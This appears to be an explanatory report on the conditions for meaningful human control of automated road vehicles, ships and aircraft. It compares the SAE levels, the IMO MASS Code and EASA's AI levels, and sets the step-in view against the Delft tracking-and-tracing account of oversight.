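# The conditions for meaningful human control of automated road vehicles, ships and aircraft

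## What human control means in a car, on a ship and in an aircraft

People have meaningful human control of an automated system when they can shape what it does and can fairly be held responsible for it. A person who is present in name only does not have this control. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and researchers now apply it to cars, ships and aircraft that steer themselves for part or all of a journey. Most of these vehicles still have a person in charge. On the road, this is usually the driver. On a ship it is the master, and in an aircraft it is the pilot in command, both of whom are legally responsible for safe operation. Some vehicles also have a remote operator, who drives, supervises or assists the vehicle from outside, typically from a control room called a remote operations centre.

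### The same trouble in three places

A car is crawling along a motorway under a system that does all the driving in traffic jams. Ahead, police are directing traffic off at an exit because of a crash, and the software cannot interpret the scene, so it sounds an alert. The person in charge is in the driver's seat, perhaps reading messages, with a wheel and pedals in reach. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the car industry's standard vocabulary, is vague about how long that person has to respond. The system is expected to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the alert. If nobody responds, some cars brake to a halt in their lane.

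A cargo ship steering itself along a coast at night may close on a cluster of fishing boats that its sensors cannot tell apart. There may be an officer on the bridge, or the nearest person may be an operator ashore, watching radar and camera pictures sent over a data link. Either can slow the ship or change its course, but the operator can do so only while the link works. They will usually have minutes to act, though fewer near a coast than in open water. In both cases, a master is responsible for the ship. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' shipping agency, invited governments to apply its voluntary *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* from 1 July 2026. The code calls for a human master in every mode of operation, including those with nobody aboard.

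An airliner is cruising when ice blocks its speed sensors, the readings disagree and the autopilot disconnects. The two pilots at the controls are trained for this and have height to spare, but they must immediately fly by hand because an aircraft cannot pull over. Until then they were mostly watching. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *The journey to an autonomous transport system* (2020), which summarises a British expert roundtable, describes the pilot's typical job as supervising the automation and handling take-off and landing.

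Six conditions for meaningful human control recur in the rules and research for all three modes of transport. The person must know and understand what is happening, which is hard for a driver looking up from a phone. They must have time to act. They must also have a working way to intervene and the authority to use it. They must be fit for the task, which means being competent and attentive and having a bearable workload. One known person or body must be responsible at each moment, and it is harder to tell who that is on a ship with a master, a watch officer and an operator ashore than in a car with one occupant. Finally, investigators need a record from which to reconstruct what happened.

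### Driving, supervising and assisting from a distance

The term "remote operator" covers three jobs that need different equipment. One is the remote driver, who steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. SAE International does not count remote driving as automation, and its definition of a remote driver includes someone who stands beside a car and parks it with a button on the key fob.

A remote assistant gives information or advice to an automated driving system that cannot proceed, but does not take over the driving. The system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated limits. If a driverless car stops for an object in its lane, for example, the assistant can look through the car's cameras, recognise an empty bag and instruct the system to carry on. In *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper on human control in road traffic, Calvert, Johnsen and George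 describe a car stuck behind double-parked vehicles. Its safety settings keep it from crossing the solid centre line until staff at a traffic management centre give permission.

Remote supervision lies between these. The supervisor watches one or more vehicles and has to step in when something goes wrong. SAE International has no such term and reserves "supervise" for a driver who is using driver assistance. Its nearest equivalent is the "remote fallback-ready user", who does not have to watch the road but must respond to an alert, and on responding becomes a remote driver. The International Maritime Organization does not make these distinctions in its definition of a remote operator, which is a qualified person who operates some or all of a ship's functions from a remote operations centre. A rule or study about "remote operators" can therefore concern quite different work, depending on who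 wrote it.

### How each transport mode grades automation

SAE defines six levels of driving automation for cars. For ships, the International Maritime Organization used four degrees of autonomy in a scoping exercise, completed in 2021, that examined which of its existing rules would fit autonomous ships. For aircraft, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, grades applications of artificial intelligence.

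| Grade | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Car, Level 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | The driver does all the driving |
| Car, Level 1 | Steers, or manages speed | The driver does the rest and supervises |
| Car, Level 2 | Steers and manages speed | The driver watches the road and supervises |
| Car, Level 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | A user must respond to a request to intervene |
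| Car, Level 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions and reaches a safe stop by itself | Nobody needs to intervene |
| Car, Level 5 | Does the same wherever a typically skilled driver could drive | Nobody needs to intervene |
| Ship, degree one | Automates some processes and supports decisions | Seafarers aboard operate the ship |
| Ship, degree two | Carries out commands from another location | Remote operators run the ship; seafarers aboard can take over |
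| Ship, degree three | Carries out commands from another location | Remote operators run the ship; nobody is aboard |
| Ship, degree four | Makes decisions and determines actions by itself | No fixed role |
| Aircraft, AI Level 1 | Enhances human capabilities | People decide and act with its help |
| Aircraft, AI Level 2 | Takes decisions automatically, in a team with people | People oversee it |
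| Aircraft, AI Level 3 | Performs "advanced automation" | The human user is remote or absent |

The SAE levels classify features, so the same car can be at Level 1 on a country road, Level 3 in a traffic jam and Level 4 in a car park. The level depends on how driving roles are divided between the person and the system. A system that sometimes needs a remote person to drive the vehicle out of trouble is at Level 3, even if nobody is in the car, whereas one that needs only advice can be at Level 4. The level does not depend on whether the person is able to perform their role, so a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat is still, by definition, the fallback-ready user. The manufacturer assigns the level from its own design intent, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify it.

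Level 3 also depends on a fine distinction between monitoring and being receptive. SAE International expects a Level 3 user to respond reliably to an alert without having been monitoring, much as a person can react to a fire alarm without having watched it. This assumes that people will respond reliably, and the definition of Level 3 includes no evidence that they will.

The four degrees for ships have a different weakness. Each combines how much the software decides with where the people are, and one degree has to cover the whole ship. No single degree fits a ship that leaves port under its crew, crosses open water on an autonomous navigation system and is operated remotely at the far end, while its engine room runs itself throughout. The International Maritime Organization's 2026 code instead describes modes of operation function by function, and the mode can change during a voyage. For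 each mode, the ship's documents should identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, whether a human or software performs them, who supervises, where everyone is, and which other people and systems take part. This is a great improvement for assigned responsibility. It does not by itself show how busy the supervisor is, though the code does mention adding a second ship to a remote operations centre as a possible reason to review the approval.

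Lisinska's *Autonomous vehicles* (2021), which compares policy for cars, drones and ships, found no settled international definition. It reproduced another scale for ships, from a 2018 British code of practice, with six levels based on who decides. At the "directed" level, the vessel suggests actions and waits for a command. At "delegated", it announces what it is about to do and proceeds unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. At "monitored", it acts first and reports afterwards. This scale describes the operator's real position better than the four degrees do, because it takes time into account. However, a veto gives little control to an operator who has not understood the announcement.

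EASA's scale applies only to artificial intelligence, mainly machine learning, so a conventional autopilot, such as the one the airline pilots in the example were supervising, has no grade on it. EASA added guidance on Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent during the operation, in a proposed third issue of its concept paper on artificial intelligence. A Level 2 grade alone does not specify what the person overseeing the system must be able to see or how quickly they must act.

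### Limits, fallback states, takeovers and overrides

On the SAE scale, every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has a limited operational design domain, the set of conditions (place, weather, traffic, speed, state of the equipment) for which its makers designed it. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that may drive only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

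The edge of a domain is often unclear. For example, a motorway system that needs visible lane lines can handle a short stretch of worn paint by using a digital map or following the car in front. If the lines stay missing for longer, the system issues a request to intervene and the person drives manually. This transfer of control from the system to a person is called a takeover.

A vehicle that cannot continue as planned enters a fallback state, a low-risk state that its designers have defined in advance. Road rules call this a minimal risk condition, and for cars it means a stable stop. For example, a driverless shuttle with a fault switches on its hazard lights, pulls on to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. Under the International Maritime Organization's code, each system on a ship has its own operational design domain, and the ship as a whole has an "operational envelope". When one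 system leaves its domain but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state and carries on. When the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a fallback state, and if it goes beyond that too, contingency plans apply. The definition of a fallback state does not require the ship to stop, which is sensible because a stopped ship in a tidal channel drifts. An airliner in cruise cannot stop until it lands.

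In an override, the person starts the change by taking control of a function from the automated system running it. An officer who sees the ship turning towards a shoal and switches to manual steering has overridden the navigation system. The maritime code also uses the word for taking a function away from remote operation. In cars, more automation can mean less power to override. According to SAE International, a system at Levels 1 to 3 disengages immediately when the driver or user demands it, whereas one at Level 4 or 5 may delay disengaging. Its designers may even rule out a human fallback to reduce the risk of a crash, which can leave a person in the driver's seat with no means to intervene.

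### From weapons to transport

The two main vocabularies disagree on the word "control". SAE International strongly discourages using it loosely, because its engineering, legal and everyday meanings differ and because saying that a driver "does not have control" may wrongly suggest that the human has no authority left. The International Maritime Organization defines it as "purposeful action on or in a process, to meet specified objectives", so by its definition either a person or software can control a ship. Neither usage describes what people want when they ask for meaningful control.

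The demand for meaningful human control grew out of the debate over lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, date the surge in that debate to about 2013 and cite uses of the phrase from 2014, including a paper by the British campaign group Article 36. In 2015 Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk and about a thousand researchers brought the phrase to a wide public with an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Calvert and colleagues date the concept to 2015, but it had already appeared in papers from 2014.

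The principle of meaningful human control won wide agreement before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, set out to develop one, starting with what the phrase was meant to exclude. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop without being in control. Even a person whose actions affect the outcome may be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do. Criminal responsibility also usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a law that simply names somebody as responsible may be unfair to that person and hard to enforce in court. Where those conditions are not met, there is a risk of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible.

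These ideas also apply beyond weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a 2016 crash in which a driver died because the car's system misidentified a large white truck as sky, and they end by extending their account to self-driving cars. Calvert and colleagues developed the account further for road traffic. In their framework, human purposes also shape how a vehicle behaves through its design limits, legislation, and road markings and signals. The person who oversees the vehicle may be a passenger, an employee in a control centre or, less directly, the designer.

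There are three competing views of what meaningful human control requires in transport. The first is that the person in charge must be able to step in. The second, the Delft account, instead requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking) and that its conduct be traceable to a person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing). The third is that safety should rest on the machine, so that no one's life depends on a person stepping in.

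## The view that the person in charge must be able to step in

On this view, a person controls a vehicle only if they can understand what it is doing, judge whether that is right and intervene in time if it is not. Making someone the master of a ship or putting them in a driver's seat does not give them these abilities. Designers, employers and regulators have to ensure that the person has them. If they fail to do so, nobody is in control, even if someone is officially in charge.

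Supporters of this view argue that a vehicle will sooner or later leave its operational design domain or meet something its designers did not foresee, and that a capable person is then the last safeguard. Critics answer that people are poor supervisors. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reviewed the evidence and found it mixed. People miss errors when they trust a system too much and override accurate outputs when they trust it too little, but operators have also caught automated systems' errors. Supporters can accept these findings and reply that if a supervisor missed an error because the display hid it, the remedy is a better display.

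Gunhild Sætren, a professor who manages the Arctic Safety Centre in Svalbard, says in Maritimt's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* that meaningful control "requires real authority, situational awareness, time, and the genuine ability to intervene". Situational awareness means perceiving the surroundings and the state of the vehicle, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next.

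The view also ties control to fair blame, because the knowledge and power a person needs to prevent a collision also make it reasonable to hold them responsible for one. Ensuring that the person in charge has both therefore makes the vehicle safer and blame fairer.

### The published lists

The oldest of the lists comes from the weapons debate. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for an American think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned that without a clear definition "meaningful human control" might be "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They examined what campaigners had said and how armed forces use existing weapons, and identified three components of such control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and the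 weapon's design and testing and the operators' training ensure effective control over its use.

A person can meet this standard without direct sight or long deliberation. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range and relies entirely on sensors and computers. In their judgement, the pilot still has meaningful control.

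In *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2018) applied the three components to cars. They did so because drivers have learned to handle a vehicle, while automated driving requires them to supervise it. Their summary reduces the third component to operator training and drops the design and testing of the machine. This omission matters because training cannot make up for an override that does not work.

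Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, started from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. An overseer can do this reliably only if they meet four requirements:

- **Causal power** is the power to make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world, here the risk. A broken stop button gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option".
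- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve. It need not be perfect.
- **Self-control** is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. A severely sleep-deprived overseer lacks it. So does an ordinary person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles if the job is so dull that their mind cannot help wandering.
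- **Fitting intentions** are intentions that suit the role. The overseer wants to reduce risk and gives other interests their proper weight.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. They caution against reading this as a legal definition. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave "sufficient" open, because an overseer may need a stop button for a factory robot but only a way to disregard the advice of a university admissions tool. They do not settle how much power or knowledge is enough on a ship or in a car.

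In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the lawyer Leite Neves da Luz finds four dimensions of a ship master's control in the International Maritime Organization's new code. The epistemic dimension is accurate, timely and intelligible information. The temporal dimension is a real opportunity to intervene before delay or the speed of the automation removes it. The organisational dimension is clear lines of authority between the master, remote operators, people aboard and the company. The evidentiary dimension is the ability to reconstruct afterwards how people and software exercised control.

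Leite Neves da Luz calls the main danger a "capability gap", in which a master has a responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means to fulfil it. For example, masters have a duty to help people in distress at sea. A master ashore can send an uncrewed ship towards people in the water, but cannot rescue them unless the ship has equipment that can recover them without a crew. The means of control can therefore include the ship's equipment as well as an override.

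The Norwegian research institute SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) study the subject through human factors, the study of how people work with technology. Their main project, SINTEF's *MAS*, was started by oil and gas companies in Norway and Canada, which feared that digital systems could cause disasters if designers neglected the people using them. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control in Digitalization, Automation/AI, and Remote Oversight*, define control through design, operations and learning. Designers analyse tasks to keep mental workload manageable, and build displays and alarms that support situational awareness. In operation, organisations train people, manage changes and look after people's physical and mental condition. After an accident, investigators treat "human error" as the start of their analysis. Johnsen and Park describe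 what an organisation has to do for years beforehand to provide what, according to Sterz and colleagues, one person needs at a given moment.

### How the lists become six conditions

None of these lists contains all six conditions. This report compiles the six from published items, and the table shows which items went into each.

| Condition | Heikoop and colleagues | Sterz and colleagues | Leite Neves da Luz | The Norwegian researchers |
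|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Informed decisions; knowledge of lawfulness and context | Epistemic access | Epistemic dimension | Situational awareness |
| Time | No item | Time pressure, as an obstacle only | Temporal dimension | Time to understand and decide |
| Means | No item | Causal power | Override (temporal); authority (organisational) | Authority and ability to intervene |
| Fitness | Training | Self-control; fitting intentions | No item | Competence, workload, physical and mental condition |
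| Assigned responsibility | No item | No item | Organisational dimension | Clearly defined responsibility |
| Record | No item | Log files, as an aid to understanding | Evidentiary dimension | Learning from accidents, which needs a record |

Some of these placements are open to dispute. In transport, time deserves its own place because it varies so much between a car and a ship, and because engineers can measure it. Sterz and colleagues have a good reason for leaving it out of their definition, since a person who knows enough and can still act must have had enough time. Competence also deserves its own place, because a licensing authority can examine it before a journey but cannot examine what a driver will know at a particular second. Sterz and colleagues leave it out because a competent person is roughly someone who knows what to do and is able to do it, which their other requirements already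 cover.

Fitting intentions are harder to classify. They are grouped under fitness here, as a readiness to use one's abilities, but a rested and skilled supervisor may still hesitate to stop a vehicle if their employer rewards punctuality. Sterz and colleagues would call this a role conflict. Knowledge of the law belongs under information, because an employee in a traffic centre who lets a car cross a solid centre line needs to know whether that is legal as well as whether the road is clear.

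Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) support assigned responsibility in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They argue that oversight never arises incidentally, and that an organisation has to designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure. They allow several people to share the work, with one watching in real time, for instance, while developers look for trends over weeks. The condition that one known person or body must be in charge at each moment is stricter. It follows the practice for ship masters, several of whom may serve during a voyage, but only one at a time.

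### A stop button and a late picture

Suppose a remote operator supervises a driverless shuttle travelling through a town at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour). The operator has a working stop button, but the camera picture arrives one second late and a command takes half a second to reach the brakes. The operator needs 1.5 seconds to recognise a danger and press the button, and the brakes slow the shuttle by 5 metres per second every second. A pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead.

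Without the delays, the shuttle would travel 15 metres while the operator reacted and 10 metres while braking, and it would stop 5 metres short of the pedestrian. With them, it travels 10 × (1 + 1.5 + 0.5) = 30 metres before the brakes act, so it reaches the pedestrian at full speed. The figures are invented, but for any vehicle, each second of delay adds to its stopping distance the distance it covers in that second.

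The fault is hard to find with the three components from the weapons debate, as Heikoop and colleagues summarise them, because the operator may be well trained and make a conscious decision on a picture that was accurate when the camera took it. The four requirements of Sterz and colleagues make it easier to find. The operator has causal power over the shuttle but none over this particular risk. If nobody has told them that the picture is delayed, they also lack epistemic access. They may then press the button after the shuttle has rolled on to a level crossing, where it should not stop. Leite Neves da Luz's temporal dimension covers the fault directly, since he lists latency among the things that can leave no meaningful opportunity to intervene.

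At half the speed, the shuttle covers 15 metres before the brakes act and 2.5 metres while braking, so it stops well short of the pedestrian, even with the same operator reaction time and data link. The same delays would hardly matter on a ship in open water, where the operator usually has minutes to respond. Whether a stop button gives the operator control therefore depends as much on the vehicle's speed and surroundings as on the button.

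### How one failure spreads

The shuttle's operator had the means to step in but too little time to use them. Poor information can also use up time. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies, including one in which people monitored six cargo ships remotely using conventional radar, electronic charts and cameras not adapted for work ashore. Their situational awareness suffered and they made decisions more slowly, although the same kinds of equipment are mature technology on a ship's bridge.

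Lacking the means to step in may also affect how much a supervisor knows. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment recorded how participants felt, so it does not prove that those without a choice knew less. But supervisors who believe they cannot affect the outcome have little reason to keep watching.

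Fitness comes before most of the other conditions. Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power and epistemic access often depend on self-control, but not the reverse. A supervisor whose attention has drifted does not take in even an excellent display or use the minutes available to act.

If no one is assigned responsibility, two people with good information and working controls may each leave the decision to the other. This can easily happen when one remote operations centre hands a ship to another and the outgoing master gives up control before the incoming one understands the situation. Gaube and colleagues warn that assigning responsibility without the other conditions creates an illusion of control, because people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

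Without a record, investigators cannot tell whether anyone could realistically have intervened, although the operator is no less able to act at the critical moment. The shuttle's operator might take the blame while the delay went uncorrected. Leite Neves da Luz therefore wants researchers to use trials of the new ship code to study near misses and unsuccessful interventions, which may be more informative than a count of voyages without casualties. But Sterz and colleagues suggest that requiring overseers to report each override may discourage intervention, because they may leave a wrong output alone if they fear they could not justify changing it.

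### The most is asked of people when they are least engaged

The main weakness of this view is that automation takes away the everyday involvement people need to intervene well. Stig Ole Johnsen, quoted by Maritimt, says that people must step in "precisely when they are least engaged in the system". Industry slides from 2020 on SINTEF's website give the operator's complaint as "Nothing happens for hours, and then all hell breaks loose." As automation improves, interventions become rarer, but the remaining ones tend to be harder.

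In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) used driving-test requirements, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and advanced driving courses to count what a newly licensed European driver needs in an ordinary car. They counted 128 skills, 254 rules and 65 kinds of behaviour for unfamiliar situations, such as recognising and handling a skid. At SAE Level 2, the driver needs only 114 of the skills, but the behaviours for unfamiliar situations rise to 81 because supervising the system creates new ones. At Level 3, the totals can fall as low as 43 skills, 66 rules and 34 behaviours. When the system asks for help, however, the driver again needs the full set for manual driving, after a period without using it.

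A year after applying the three components to drivers, the same team concluded that relying on the driver as a fallback "appears to be misplaced". They suggested that designers, or possibly control-room operators, might be better placed to bear responsibility. The team's counts are only a rough guide, because they give checking the tyres the same weight as emergency braking, rely partly on inference and have not been tested on drivers. Still, given these counts, it is difficult to argue that a short alert restores everything a driver needs.

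Moving the job to a control room does not remove the difficulty, because supervisors there also sit through long quiet periods. One response is to improve the job itself. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts oversaw software that marked student tests. They often checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, insight into the software's decisions, a meaningful contribution and contact with colleagues. Overseeing test marking differs greatly from supervising ships, but boredom and an unclear role are plausible problems in both jobs.

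Suryana (2026) proposes in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If this is right, operators will feel less responsible as they come to trust the system.

Holders of this view often cite aviation as evidence that preparation can overcome these problems. In 2009, the pilots of US Airways Flight 1549 landed safely on the Hudson River after a bird strike disabled both engines. Maritimt attributes their success to decades of investment in cockpit design, simulator training and teamwork, as well as to exceptional piloting. The landing is strong evidence for training. But the strike came shortly after take-off, when pilots are already busy flying, so the landing is weak evidence about how someone would respond after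 four hours of watching a screen.

Johnsen and Park note that it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. They are writing about safety-critical work in general, and many driving emergencies are simpler. An operator may have ten minutes on a ship in open water, but not in a Level 3 car that keeps driving for only several seconds after an alert. If a driver needs longer than the car allows, someone who holds this view consistently must either conclude that the driver is not in control or require the car to cope by itself until the driver is ready.

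## The view that control means a system answering to human reasons

A group of philosophers, psychologists and engineers at Delft University of Technology argues that a car can be under human control even if it leaves its driver too little time to take over. In their view, control depends on whether the vehicle responds to the relevant human reasons and whether someone, not necessarily the driver, understands it well enough to take responsibility for it.

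### A theory of responsibility, extended to machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based the account on a theory of when people are responsible for their everyday actions. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza argue that a responsible person has "guidance control" over an action, which depends on the process by which the person decides. The process must be moderately responsive to reasons, so that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. The process must also be the person's own, which means they see that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for those decisions.

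Someone with severe agoraphobia may see good reason to go out and help an injured person in the street, and still be unable to. They are excused because their way of deciding does not respond to that reason. But someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, because they chose to decide that way.

This theory does not depend on a special power of free choice that machines lack, so handing a decision to a machine does not by itself end anyone's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a vehicle's software as part of the process by which people act. They then apply Fischer and Ravizza's requirements for a single mind to the whole arrangement, including its people, software, roads and rules. They take no position on whether the theory is right about responsibility in general.

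### Tracking

To satisfy the tracking condition, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software lie between the people and the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For a car and a pedestrian, this gives two tests:

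- If a pedestrian were in the lane, the car would register one.
- If no pedestrian were in the lane, the car would not register one.

Both tests concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough. One image classifier told wolves from huskies very reliably, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a car that had learned to brake for zebra crossings instead of pedestrians would pass every trial held at a crossing, but might hit someone crossing elsewhere.

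Tracking requires the car not only to register the pedestrian but also to act on the relevant people's reasons and change its behaviour when those reasons change. If a city lowers the speed limit outside a school, for example, the car has to slow down there. No real system does all this without error, so somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

Tracking also depends on what people know. Suppose an aircraft's fuel gauge always reads 10 per cent too high. A crew that knows this can see a reading of 5.5 tonnes and work out that they have 5. For a new crew that does not know about the error, the same gauge does not track the fuel. A change of crew can therefore break tracking even if the aircraft stays the same.

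The definition does not specify whose reasons count. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the written traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road count, but possibly not one driver's private interpretation of them.

### Tracing

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately judge them for those effects because of their role.

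Philosophers use the idea of tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash they were in no state to prevent. The responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

In aviation, responsibility can be traced to many people. Collision-avoidance systems make an aircraft swerve to safety, and pilots defer to them by default in split-second emergencies but can override them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots should check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this and later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible for the neglect. But pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of those people failed, that person may be responsible. Designers therefore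 owe pilots a system that pilots can check.

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes a car that people can drive manually or automatically, where the manufacturer has one of the two kinds of understanding that tracing requires and the driver has the other. The manufacturer knows the limits of the software and of human attention, but uses its terms and conditions to shift responsibility for accidents to the driver. The driver accepts the responsibility but overestimates the car, or their own ability to take over. A focus group of 11 Dutch driving examiners, reported in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022), provides some evidence that this happens in practice. The examiners said that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that drivers understand the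 assistance systems in their cars.

The phrase "in a position to understand" suggests that the opportunity to understand is enough, even if the manual sits unread in the glove compartment. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also write that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if its commanders do not perceive its actions as their own. This stricter reading, which requires actual awareness, is better for safety because an unread manual doesn't prevent accidents. But it makes control depend on a state of mind that, if Suryana is right, fades as people come to trust the system.

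### An empty seat and a held wheel

A vehicle with nobody at the controls can satisfy both conditions. Suppose a driverless shuttle cannot deal safely with cyclists, so the city gives it a separate lane. The public's reasons for protecting cyclists now govern where the shuttle goes, even though it cannot recognise a bicycle. If a manager knows about this limit and accepts responsibility for it, the shuttle also satisfies the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose separate lanes for this purpose.

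Driverless metros already work in a similar way. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, count 64 fully automated metros in 42 cities in 2018. The tracks are physically separate from other traffic, and control-room staff monitor the metros continuously. Calvert and colleagues know of no major accident caused primarily by automation failure, but they add that data on minor mishaps are limited.

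A car can fail the tracking condition even when a driver is holding the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concede that a car with driver assistance responds to its driver in one sense, since it turns when the driver steers and slows when the driver brakes. But a driver who has let the car take over also wants to arrive alive. If the software fails to detect both an obstacle and the fact that the driver is not going to react, the car acts on the driver's wish to stop steering but not on the wish to get home. They find this fault in the Tesla involved in the fatal crash of 2016. More automation would have given the driver more control in such a case, because the car could have been designed to slow down and stop once its driver ignored repeated warnings.

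### From distant reasons to near ones

People have many reasons at once for wanting a vehicle to do something. A driver turns right to leave the motorway, to get home and to be rested for work tomorrow. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order these reasons by how closely they relate to the vehicle's behaviour. Near reasons are simple and usually close in time to the behaviour, while distant reasons are more complex and influence it through the nearer ones.

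Mecacci and Santoni de Sio start from a model of driving by the traffic psychologist John Michon (1985), who distinguished strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control. The model fits automated cars well, because software can take over the lower levels and leave the strategy to a person. But it is too weak as a definition of control. Someone who only chose the destination would count as being in control, and the model does not distinguish human from software controllers, though only humans can be responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore extend the scale beyond the driver's plans to the norms and values of a society.

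| Distance | Example of a reason | Who typically has it | Michon's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest | People should help the victims of a crash | Society and government | None |
| Far | Get home safely | Driver or passenger | Strategic |
| Nearer | Overtake the van | Driver | Tactical |
| Nearest | Brake now | Driver | Operational |

To show how a designer could use the scale, they propose two rules for a car. The car should respond to a near reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distant one. Among the reasons that pass this test, it should respond to the nearest.

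In one story, Lucy is driving home manually in thick fog. The car lets her because her wish to steer doesn't conflict with any more distant reason. When a wreck appears in her lane, her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely, and the car swerves around it. In the other story, John reaches the same wreck with the autopilot on. He knows he has a duty to stop and help, but he is tired and pushes the accelerator. The car disconnects his pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help. The duty to rescue prevails because it is more distant than John's plan to go home.

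On the Delft account, John's car is under human control because it answers to society's reasons, whereas on the view that the person in charge must be able to step in, the car has taken away his means of control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that another policy could give more weight to the driver's freedom, and they say that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

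The rules also raise a practical problem, since a car would have to understand reasons to notice that two of them conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the people in the system, or clever design, can supply that understanding. This is plausible for a separate lane, but less so for John's car, which has to recognise a crash, a legal duty and an unwilling driver within seconds.

Delay does not affect how the scale orders reasons. A vehicle on Mars might respond to a steering command from Earth after about 14 minutes, and the command would still be the nearest reason. In traffic, though, delay matters a great deal for control. The driverless shuttle with the late camera picture would respond to its operator's wish to stop, but only after hitting the pedestrian. The scale shows which reasons a vehicle should answer to, but a designer still has to work out how quickly the vehicle must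 respond.

### Turning the conditions into design requirements

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to build to. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, derive four properties from them that designers can work on:

- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out where it ought to operate as well as where it can, and the software stays within it.
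- People and software have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. A driver who believes that the car is in control, in a car designed on the assumption that the driver is, shows what happens otherwise.
- People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
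- Explicit links connect what the software does with human decisions. Those who make a decision with moral implications know at the time that they are responsible for it, and investigators can later work back from an outcome to the decisions behind it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider each property necessary but do not claim that the four together are sufficient. They do not specify how much of each is enough, and they admit that their requirement for explicit links may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

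These properties include much of what the rival view requires. Compatible pictures require information. Ability includes competence and time, since a driver alerted at the very last second cannot steer the car to safety. The links to past decisions require a record. The main difference is that the four properties apply to every person with a relevant part in the system, including its designers, while the rival view's conditions apply mainly to the person in charge of the vehicle.

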